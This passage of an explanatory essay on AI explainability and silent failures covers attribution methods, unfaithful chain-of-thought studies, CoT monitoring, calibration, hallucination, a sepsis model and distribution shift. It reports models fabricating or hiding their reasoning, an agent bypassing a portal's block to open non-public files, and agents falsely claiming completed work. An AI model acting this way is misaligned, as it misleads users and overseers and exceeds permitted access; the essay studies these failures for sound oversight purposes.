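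Like the complexity results for tree ensembles, this is a worst-case result. It shows that credits can mislead about local behaviour, but a trained model need not contain a correction designed to make them do so. Bilodeau and colleagues' practical advice, which doesn't depend on the worst case, is to define the task first. Once the task is clear, running the model again on changed inputs can do better than many complex attribution methods. To find out whether a £2,000 raise would help, the bank can add £2,000 to the applicant's income and look at the new score. Counterfactual explanations use the same method, which takes a lot of computation only when the question involves many variables changing together.

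### Narrower questions

Defenders of attribution can accept most of these results. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* takes no position on the general value of explanations, and treats them as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model. Adebayo and colleagues reject a method only when it lacks a sensitivity that the task requires. On this view, an attribution is useful when the user has stated a question that it can be used to answer.

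SHAP can prove that a model uses a variable. If a program calculates the correlation-breaking version exactly, a variable that the model ignores always gets a credit of zero, so any other value shows that the model uses it. A developer who suspects that a medical classifier relies on a hospital's name could confirm this with one non-zero credit. A credit at or near zero does not prove that the model ignores the variable, because positive and negative effects can cancel, and a model like Slack's can push the credit for a forbidden variable close to zero. With the correlation-keeping version, even a non-zero credit does not prove that the model uses a variable, since that version gave the unused x₂ a credit of 0.25.

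The older experiments that Krishna and colleagues cite give reason to doubt that people draw the right inferences from explanations. Kaur and colleagues found in 2020 that data scientists did not understand the leading interpretability tools well and could not use them effectively to debug models. In the same year, Lakkaraju and Bastani found that misleading explanations could persuade domain experts to trust a biased model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had reported in 2018 that people could become worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes when the model was supposedly interpretable. This last result concerns simple models shown in full, so it is only indirect evidence about attributions. It also counts against assuming that Cynthia Rudin's proposal to replace explained black boxes with readable models would solve the problem by itself. None of these experiments followed refused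 applicants to see whether an explanation helped them get credit or overturn a wrong decision.

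## Do language models report their real reasons?

A bank that assessed applicants with a language model could ask the model why it had refused someone, instead of using LIME or SHAP. The answer would be clear and sensible but might not be the real reason, because the model generates explanations as it does all its text, by predicting one token after another, and a plausible reason is a good prediction whether or not it is the real one.

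Lindsey and colleagues found a simple example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. Their attribution graph for this answer has two main paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other looks up the sum's last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens.

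Children learn that method at school, but the graph shows no sign of it. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training data, whereas the paths that do the adding emerged because they made its answers more accurate. Neither process required the explanation to match the paths.

### Reasoning written before the answer

In the addition example, the explanation came after the answer and so could not have influenced it. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, because the model processes everything it has written so far each time it predicts a token. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought because this helps with hard problems.

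Many researchers also treat a model's chain of thought as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that built chain of thought into a model or dataset regarded it as a way to make models interpretable. Of the 42 medical papers, 16 did.

The reasoning a language model writes before its answer is not always the reasoning it used. Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using graphs of the model's internal computation. In one, the problem required the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that the model did work out the square root of 64. In another, the problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the graph suggests that it guessed.

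In the third case, the model had to calculate the same cosine and multiply it by 5, but the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from 4, which required a cosine of 0.8, and wrote 0.8 as if it had calculated it. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's reasoning changed to reach the new one. But in the square-root problem, it still calculated 8 as the root of 64 whatever answer the user suggested.

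These experiments show a model inventing its reasoning, but Lindsey and colleagues chose the prompts with a clear guess about what they would find. Their method also can't explain why the model relied on the user's answer, because it holds attention patterns fixed.

### The hint test

Researchers can look for unfaithful reasoning without examining the inside of a model. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the usual method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added biasing cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues systematically changed models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. The test works as follows:

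1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D.
3. Keep the question only if the model switches to D.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of these switched answers in which the model mentions the hint.

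Chen and colleagues applied the test to two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six types of hint, including appeals to an authority and answers placed in the question's metadata or in what looked like grading code. Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters are public, asking each model 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six types, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs, or about 29% of those with a hint. The rates given below for Chen and colleagues come from Young's paper.

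| Model | Tested by | Mentioned the hint that changed its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chen and colleagues | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chen and colleagues | 39% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of the 12) | Young | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of the 12) | Young | 89.9% |

A model's family and training method predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did. Across Young's models, the rate was 53.9% for hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with people, but 35.5% for "consistency" hints. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

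These figures depend on who or what judges whether a text mentions a hint. When Young had three automated methods classify the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints that invited agreement, some methods' classifications matched barely more often than they would by chance. The choice of method could explain a ten-point gap between models, but not the 50-point gap between the best and worst of the 12.

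Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. He takes this to suggest that models recognise the influence of a hint and systematically suppress it. A keyword count can't show that much, because final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, and a model may mention a hint only to dismiss it. The gap still matters to a user who sees only the final answer.

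*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which reasoning models used a hint to answer a question while writing that they saw none. Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for models that gave the same answer to logically contradictory questions, each time with a different argument. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked the reverse. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

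### What an omission proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A network's computation is spread over many components, and no short text could mention every influence on that computation. They ran the test on three small models (3 to 8 billion parameters), and it labelled at least 80% of the chains of thought unfaithful in every setting. They then examined those chains using other methods.

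One check replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the text was contributing to it. The answer changed for more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful chains in many settings, and for 60% in one. Another check retrains the model to unlearn a single step of the reasoning, then tests whether its answer changes. For one of the three models, at least half of the chains that the researchers could test this way contained a step that affected the answer.

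Both checks measure whether the text affects the answer, not whether a reader can learn the reason from it. A hint can lead a model to write a biased argument that never mentions the hint, and that argument can then lead the model to the hinted answer. Zaman and Srivastava find that some of a hint's influence does pass through the text in this way. So the chain of thought does affect the answer, but a reader would still not know that the hint had influenced it.

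Their other argument is that a model may mention the hint if it gets more chances. They drew 128 responses to each question and calculated the probability that at least one of k responses mentions the hint:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With the professor hint, one model reached almost 0.9 for k = 16, while the other two stayed below 0.5. With hints in metadata or visual marks, extra responses made little difference.

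A model can score about 0.9 while rarely mentioning the hint. If it mentioned the hint in only 13% of its responses to every question, the chance of at least one mention in 16 responses would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. Someone who read only one explanation would see no mention of the hint 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava also say that extra responses should not help if a model is truly unfaithful. By that standard, the results for metadata and visual marks are evidence that the models are unfaithful.

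They claim only that leaving out a hint does not prove a chain of thought unfaithful, not that all chains of thought are faithful. That is right as a point about definitions, but the hint test keeps only cases in which the hint changed the answer, so the model is leaving out a deciding factor. If a bank's model refused an applicant because of her postcode and wrote three accurate sentences about her income, she would have good reason to complain, whether the bank called the explanation unfaithful or incomplete.

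### When a model has to think out loud

A safety team may not need a complete explanation of a model's reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argue that developers should have automated monitors read chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, as one safeguard among several. A chain of thought is monitorable to the extent that a reader can detect misbehaviour from it, even if it leaves out much of the reasoning.

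They give two reasons to expect this. The weaker one is that models tend to reason in writing even when they don't have to. For example, models caught exploiting flaws in their tests have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning. This tendency could disappear with different training, or if a model had reason to hide its plans.

The stronger reason is the architecture of transformers, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. Information in a transformer moves upwards through the layers. Attention can carry it to later tokens, but never back down to a lower layer. A result from the top layer can re-enter at the bottom only after the model has written it as a token. A long enough series of steps, each depending on the last, therefore has to pass through the text. People may still be unable to understand that text, and it may leave out the incriminating part. Korbak and colleagues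 expect the text to be readable by default because models learn to use language from human writing.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It gave three models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer, while others required the model to work it out. In one, a donkey bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and leaves 8, and the answer to the mathematics problem is 4 more than the pasta's original length, which makes 15.

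METR measured how often each model could solve a clue without writing any reasoning. Among 21,272 runs with clues too hard to solve this way, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. This definition of faithfulness is relaxed, since a model that gave a false source for numbers it took from the clue would still pass if it wrote out the arithmetic. When METR counted models as faithful only if they acknowledged the clue, they were not reliably faithful even on hard clues.

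A monitor can detect that a model used a clue even when the model doesn't acknowledge it. METR gave another language model the problem and the chain of thought, but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had solved the problem honestly. The monitor detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that did not. Even when the clues were ones the models could solve without writing anything, it detected 99% of the runs that used them, on average.

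False alarms would be a problem in practice. If one run in 1,000 involved misconduct, a monitor with these rates would catch about ten cases in 10,000 runs and wrongly flag about 380 others. Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful when the model can easily try again. METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually ignored them. That prompt may have made the models more likely to disclose that they used the clues, although METR's results held up under modest attempts to make the models hide their reasoning.

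Korbak and colleagues warn that monitorability may be fragile. Training that rewards only correct answers does not encourage a model to keep its reasoning in readable English. Rewarding reasoning for looking good may teach the model to hide what it is doing. New architectures might let models reason at length in lists of numbers without writing anything. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its GPT-6 Astra model is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

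### Can a model observe its own states?

Even a model that was trying to be honest could report its reasons only if it had some access to them. Asking the model doesn't show whether it has that access, because it can imitate the many descriptions people give of their thoughts in its training data. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by inserting a known concept into a model's internal activity and checking whether the model detects it.

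Lindsey found the pattern for a word such as "bread" by recording the model's activity when he asked about bread and subtracting its average activity when he asked about other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its residual stream, and asked whether it detected anything. He counted an answer only if the model reported an injection before naming the concept. If it named the concept first, the injection might have made it say "bread", and it could then have inferred from its own words that a thought had been injected.

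Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength that Lindsey found, so the rate would be lower under most other settings. When he injected nothing, the production models he tested never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which is still far below 20%. Injecting the same patterns did not make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions, which rules out a general tendency to agree.

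Some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals did worse, with high false-alarm rates. Models that had only learned to predict text also had high false-alarm rates, and none of these models did better than their false alarms would explain. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also find moderate detection rates and no false alarms, and conclude that the ability emerges largely from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

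The models also seem to need prompting. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. He calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that, apart from detecting and naming the concept, a model may make up everything in its report.

In another of his experiments, the model gave both accurate and invented reports. Lindsey forced it to answer a question with an irrelevant word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually said the word was an accident, but it was more likely to say it had meant it if he had injected the "bread" pattern into its activity before the forced answer. This suggests that the model checks its earlier activity to judge what it intended. But it also made up an explanation for why it had thought of bread, when the real cause was Lindsey's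 injection.

Noticing a concept is much simpler than identifying the reasons for one's own decision. To explain a decision, a bank's model would have to detect which parts of an application changed its output and how, and none of these experiments tests that ability.

### Concepts that are ready to be put into words

Some of a model's activity may be easier for it to report than the rest. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) examines this with the Jacobian lens, the tool that Shone and Dunlap used on neurons. The lens picks out the concepts that the model is ready to put into words, even if it never does (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). Gurnee and colleagues call the set of patterns for these concepts the J-space.

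Their experiments suggest that a model uses these patterns to reason as well as to speak. In an example from Anthropic, which published the work, Claude can use the concept of France, once it is active in the J-space, to retrieve the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally, with fluent and grammatical speech, and recalled simple facts, but it lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions.

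If this is right, some of a model's real intermediate steps are in a form it could report, but much of its processing is not. One conjecture is that the arithmetic paths in the addition example belong to the part it cannot report, which would explain why it described the school method instead. The lens finds patterns by their effect on words, so it is poorly suited to finding a reason that has no simple verbal form.

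The paper borrows its framework from a theory of human consciousness in which a small share of the brain's activity becomes available for speech and deliberate thought. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) is a commentary on the paper by two neuroscientists associated with that theory. They exchanged several rounds of comments with Lindsey while the paper was still changing, partly in response to their questions, so their review is informed but not fully independent. For someone who wants a model's reasons, whether the workspace's contents match what the model writes matters more than whether the workspace is conscious.

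Researchers have begun to check this by examining a model's internal activity alongside the text it writes. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to predict from a model's activity whether it would use a hint. Before the model wrote any reasoning, the probes did as well as a language model that read the whole chain of thought, and after the reasoning they did better. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues use a Jacobian method to describe in words how concepts develop inside the model at each token of its reasoning. They then train a classifier on these descriptions to detect unfaithful chains. Such a classifier can be no better than its training labels, and someone still has to decide whether a chain of thought that leaves out a hint counts as unfaithful.

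## Why do failures go unnoticed?

A model's explanation can mislead someone about why it gave an answer, and a wrong answer can be just as hard to notice. Conventional software often stops with an error, as when a clerk types "forty thousand" into a field that requires a number. But if she enters an applicant's monthly income where the bank's scorecard expects annual income, the scorecard returns a normal-looking score with most of the income points missing. Language models reject even fewer mistakes, because any text is a valid input.

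A silent failure is a wrong output or a loss of accuracy that raises no error or warning. A model may give a wrong answer with great confidence, or its accuracy may decline over months while every output still looks normal. An agent, a model that takes actions through tools such as a web browser, may also do harm or fail at its task without anyone noticing.

### What a confidence score promises

Many models attach a probability to each answer. A model is well calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right. Out of 1,000 predictions made at 95% confidence, a well-calibrated model would get about 50 wrong. A poorly calibrated one might get 200 wrong, four times as many as expected at that confidence level. If a bank's staff reviewed only predictions below 90% confidence, they would not review any of those 200 errors.

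The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). A program sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, and then calculates

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. The 1,000 predictions above have a gap of 0.15. If the model made another 1,000 at 60% confidence and got 600 right, that bin would have no gap, and the ECE would be 0.075.

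A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) without being useful. If 90% of borrowers repay, a model that gives every applicant a 90% chance of repaying has an ECE of zero but does not distinguish good risks from bad ones. Calibration errors can also cancel within a bin. A model that is 95% confident in every prediction, but right for 100% of homeowners and 90% of tenants, looks perfectly calibrated if the two groups are the same size.

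Guo and colleagues made calibration a prominent concern with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which reported that miscalibration was getting worse even as networks made fewer classification errors. Their simplest remedy, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by one number, T, before converting them to probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, 95% confidence corresponds to a raw score of ln 19 ≈ 2.94. Dividing by T = 2.12 gives 1.39, which corresponds to 80%. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) re-examines the 2017 claims on newer models and notes that temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged. In the example, the 200 errors would remain, but the user would know to expect them. T must be fitted to labelled data, so it may not suit inputs unlike those data, on which networks can be badly overconfident.

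### Why language models guess

A language model can also express doubt by declining to answer, but often it doesn't. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Researchers call such confident, plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

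Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, trace these errors back to pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can also serve as a test of whether a statement is valid, by accepting those whose probability is above a threshold. They prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (error rate of this test) − |V|/|E| − δ

The test is to tell valid statements from errors, given an even mix of both. |V| is the number of valid responses, |E| is the number of plausible but wrong ones, and δ is a measure of miscalibration that pretraining tends to make small. Spelling follows patterns, so the test is easy and the model makes few spelling mistakes. Birthdays follow no pattern, and there are 364 wrong answers for each person. If a person's birthday never appeared in the training data, the model can do no better on the test than a coin flip.

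The theory also gives a rough estimate of how common such errors are. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The share of facts seen only once matters because it estimates how much the model has never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

This result applies to calibrated models that have had no further training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, stresses that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. Kalai and colleagues think models keep guessing largely because of how developers score them. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit at most.

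When a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, guessing never loses. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others. It scores 60 if it abstains when unsure and 68 on average if it guesses. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error and stating this in the question. An answer with probability p of being right is then worth

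p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). The model in the example would still score 60 by abstaining, but −28 by guessing.

### How overconfident are recent models?

The penalty also provides a way to measure overconfidence. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Nature* version) tested four leading models on 4,326 short factual questions. It also tested a simple safeguard, having the model answer twice and abstain if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's scores with penalties of 0 and 1, and could be off by a point because of rounding.

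| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers. It also reduced the number of right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

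In another test, the researchers told the models how much credit they would get for abstaining. At levels equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. With a penalty of 3, answering was worthwhile only above 75% confidence, but a negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right. The test measures when models choose to answer, not the probabilities they state. Kalai and colleagues warn that it is not a controlled comparison between models. All four companies have since released newer models.

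### Is scoring to blame?

We can easily prove that guessing raises scores under the usual scoring, but it is much harder to show that this is why models guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both lack of knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate them empirically. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. This is some evidence that rewards can change how often a model guesses, but it doesn't prove that leaderboards caused the guessing.

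A leaderboard affects a model only through its developers' choices, whereas a training reward changes the model's parameters directly. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes these two influences. They coincide when developers train on benchmark problems, as some do with the mathematics set GSM8K, where a response without the right number scores zero. The paper also considers the argument that scoring encourages guessing to be stronger for multiple-choice questions, since a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, while a random birthday is right only once in 365 attempts. The gain from guessing a birthday is so small that it could easily matter less to a developer than making a trustworthy product.

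Training on human ratings may be another cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that such training rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. If so, models would still present some guesses confidently even if every benchmark changed its scoring.

The theory of pretraining errors has gaps too. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala does not define truth beyond the training distribution, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even a true one. This objection applies less to the 2025 paper, which allows errors to be any set of plausible falsehoods. Invented references are harder for the theory to explain. Most publications are mentioned many times online, so few should count as one-off facts, yet models often make up references. Kalai and colleagues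 suggest that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles.

They also concede that users rarely state how confident they want a model to be. A model could learn to abstain when a question specifies a penalty, yet still present a guess as fact when the question doesn't mention one.

### A sepsis alarm that missed two-thirds of cases

Nobody can tell from one patient's risk score whether a medical model is accurate. In 2018 the health-software company Epic Systems released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked it against the records of 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, 7% of which involved sepsis.

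Researchers tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on Michigan Medicine patients. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.63, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. At the hospital's chosen threshold, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. It missed 1,709 cases, according to NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute.

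Much of the disagreement about the accuracy of Epic's sepsis model was over what counts as sepsis, and the model had not malfunctioned. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports one of the researchers' view that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert based on that order may come too late to help.

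Complexity did not hide the problem, because the model was a logistic regression, a weighted sum like the bank's scorecard, passed through a curve to give a probability. The model was proprietary, but hospitals could test it without reading it by comparing its scores with what happened to their patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) say in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without checking them on their own data.

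Later studies of the original model gave similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUC of 0.65. In 2022 Epic released a second version, a gradient-boosted ensemble that each hospital can adjust to its own patients. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. But more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

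The new version can also fail without anyone noticing. To detect 60% of cases, the University of Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, its system would have missed more patients without showing an error message.

Measured accuracy also depends on whether one counts hospital stays or individual predictions. The model rescores each patient every 15 minutes, and a single high score is enough to flag the whole stay. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the new version had an AUC of 0.86 per stay but only 0.62 per prediction, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Staff who get that many false alarms may start to ignore alerts, including correct ones.

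### Why outcomes arrive too late, or never

The Michigan study found that a model was less accurate than its developer had reported. A model can also be accurate at first and get worse as the world changes. The direct way to detect this is to compare predictions with actual outcomes, which researchers call labels, but labels are often late, missing or influenced by the model.

If a recession makes a bank's credit scorecard inaccurate in January, the bank may have to wait two years for the full results of that month's two-year loans. Early missed payments give some warning, but meanwhile the bank keeps lending based on the same scorecard. Monitoring the scorecard's inputs for changes can signal a possible problem sooner, although it doesn't measure accuracy.

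Some outcomes are never observed. For example, the bank doesn't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If the scorecard becomes too strict, the borrowers it accepts may repay even more reliably than before, so the records will seem to show an improvement.

Hospitals have a similar problem because their records usually count a case as sepsis only if someone treated it. The definition that Wong and colleagues used in 2026 requires a laboratory culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so it leaves out patients who never received them. If 100 patients have sepsis, the model might flag 60 and doctors might recognise another 20, leaving 20 untreated. Those last 20 are recorded as healthy, so the model's failure to flag them counts as a correct prediction. Its measured detection rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%, although it really caught 60%.

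An alert can also help create the outcome that confirms it. A doctor who sees one may order a culture and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study of two emergency departments, lists this among its limitations because the alert was active throughout. Wong and colleagues acknowledge the same risk, but found that the new version did not change the rate of recorded sepsis at any of their sites. This is reassuring about the switch between versions, but it is weaker evidence that alerts have no effect on the records, because all four systems had already been using the original model's alerts.

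### Files that an agent was not meant to open

An agent can cause harm in a system that neither its developer nor its user is watching. In June 2026, OpenAI was training models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that an agent requested information from a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal blocked the request, but the agent bypassed the restriction and opened non-public files. Officials believe it did not access personal medical information, and say the portal holds aggregated statistics.

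OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September by messaging a general inbox at the agency that runs the portal. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticises the delay and says the investigation will also examine why government systems did not detect the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays in Canberra too.

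The portal refused the first request with the kind of error that ordinary software is supposed to produce, but the error did not alert anyone who could have stopped the agent. OpenAI says its models were trying to look up answers and took actions the company did not intend. A system that checked only whether the agent had found the right answer could have recorded the episode as a success.

### False reports of success

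More often, an agent fails and reports that it has succeeded. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success. For example, an airline agent tells a customer that her refund has gone through when the database contains no refund. Advani examined 1,730 failed attempts at simulated customer-service tasks by models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The agents claimed success in 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks. The telecom rate may be lower because the simulated customer could independently check whether the problem was fixed, although Advani had only one setting of this kind.

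Having other language models judge the transcript did not help much. They separated false successes from real ones with an AUC of at most 0.65, even when Advani gave them the full task specification. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had done the work. Simple classifiers trained on labelled examples of false success reached an AUC of 0.83 on new tasks from the same benchmark.

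*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on tasks they could complete. The researchers asked each model to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and to report what it had covered. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents therefore misled the user about how much they had read in more than half of all runs.

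The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read at least part of every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew there was more to check.

The rates come from only five tasks and should not be applied to all agent work. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. They also refined the tasks by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. Claude Opus 5 still had the lowest rate of misleading reports among incomplete reviews, at 59%. GPT-5.6-luna had the highest, at 96%.

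Smyth and colleagues suspect an incentive similar to the one Kalai and colleagues describe. If a grader sees only the final report, an agent that admits to skipping files may score lower than one that claims to have read them all. They did not test this explanation, but OpenAI has attributed similar false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

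Users can catch this kind of failure without understanding how the model works. Smyth and colleagues did so by comparing each report with a log of what the agent had read, which someone who sees only the final report cannot do.

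## Why do models break on unfamiliar inputs?

A model's test score usually measures how well it does on data that resemble its training data, but the data it receives in use may differ. Researchers call any such difference a distribution shift, and they call a single input unlike the training data an out-of-distribution input. Training corrects only a model's errors on the training examples, so its behaviour on other inputs depends on its design and on which patterns it happened to learn.

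### New applicants and new conditions

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, distinguish several kinds of shift. Here x stands for the inputs and y for the outcome. In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs, p(x), changes. In *concept shift*, the relation between inputs and outcome, p(y|x), changes. In *label shift*, the overall share of each outcome, p(y), changes.

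Suppose a bank that has mostly lent to settled families opens a branch near a university and starts getting many applications from students who have just moved. This change in the mix of applicants is an example of covariate shift. It can make the bank's model less accurate overall even if students repay as often as they always did. If students were 1% of past applicants, and the model was wrong about 30% of them but only 10% of everyone else, its overall error rate was 10.2%. Once students make up half of the applicants, the error rate rises to 20%.

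A recession causes concept shift. Applicants may have the same incomes and addresses as before, but fewer of them repay. The bank could notice the students from its application forms, but the forms might show no sign of the recession. The bank's old records about students are still accurate, so it needs more of them, but its records from before the recession are now misleading, and adding more would not help.

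A recession also raises the share of borrowers who default, which is label shift. Gardner and colleagues write that almost every real case is an unknown mixture of all three kinds of shift.

### Beyond the last split

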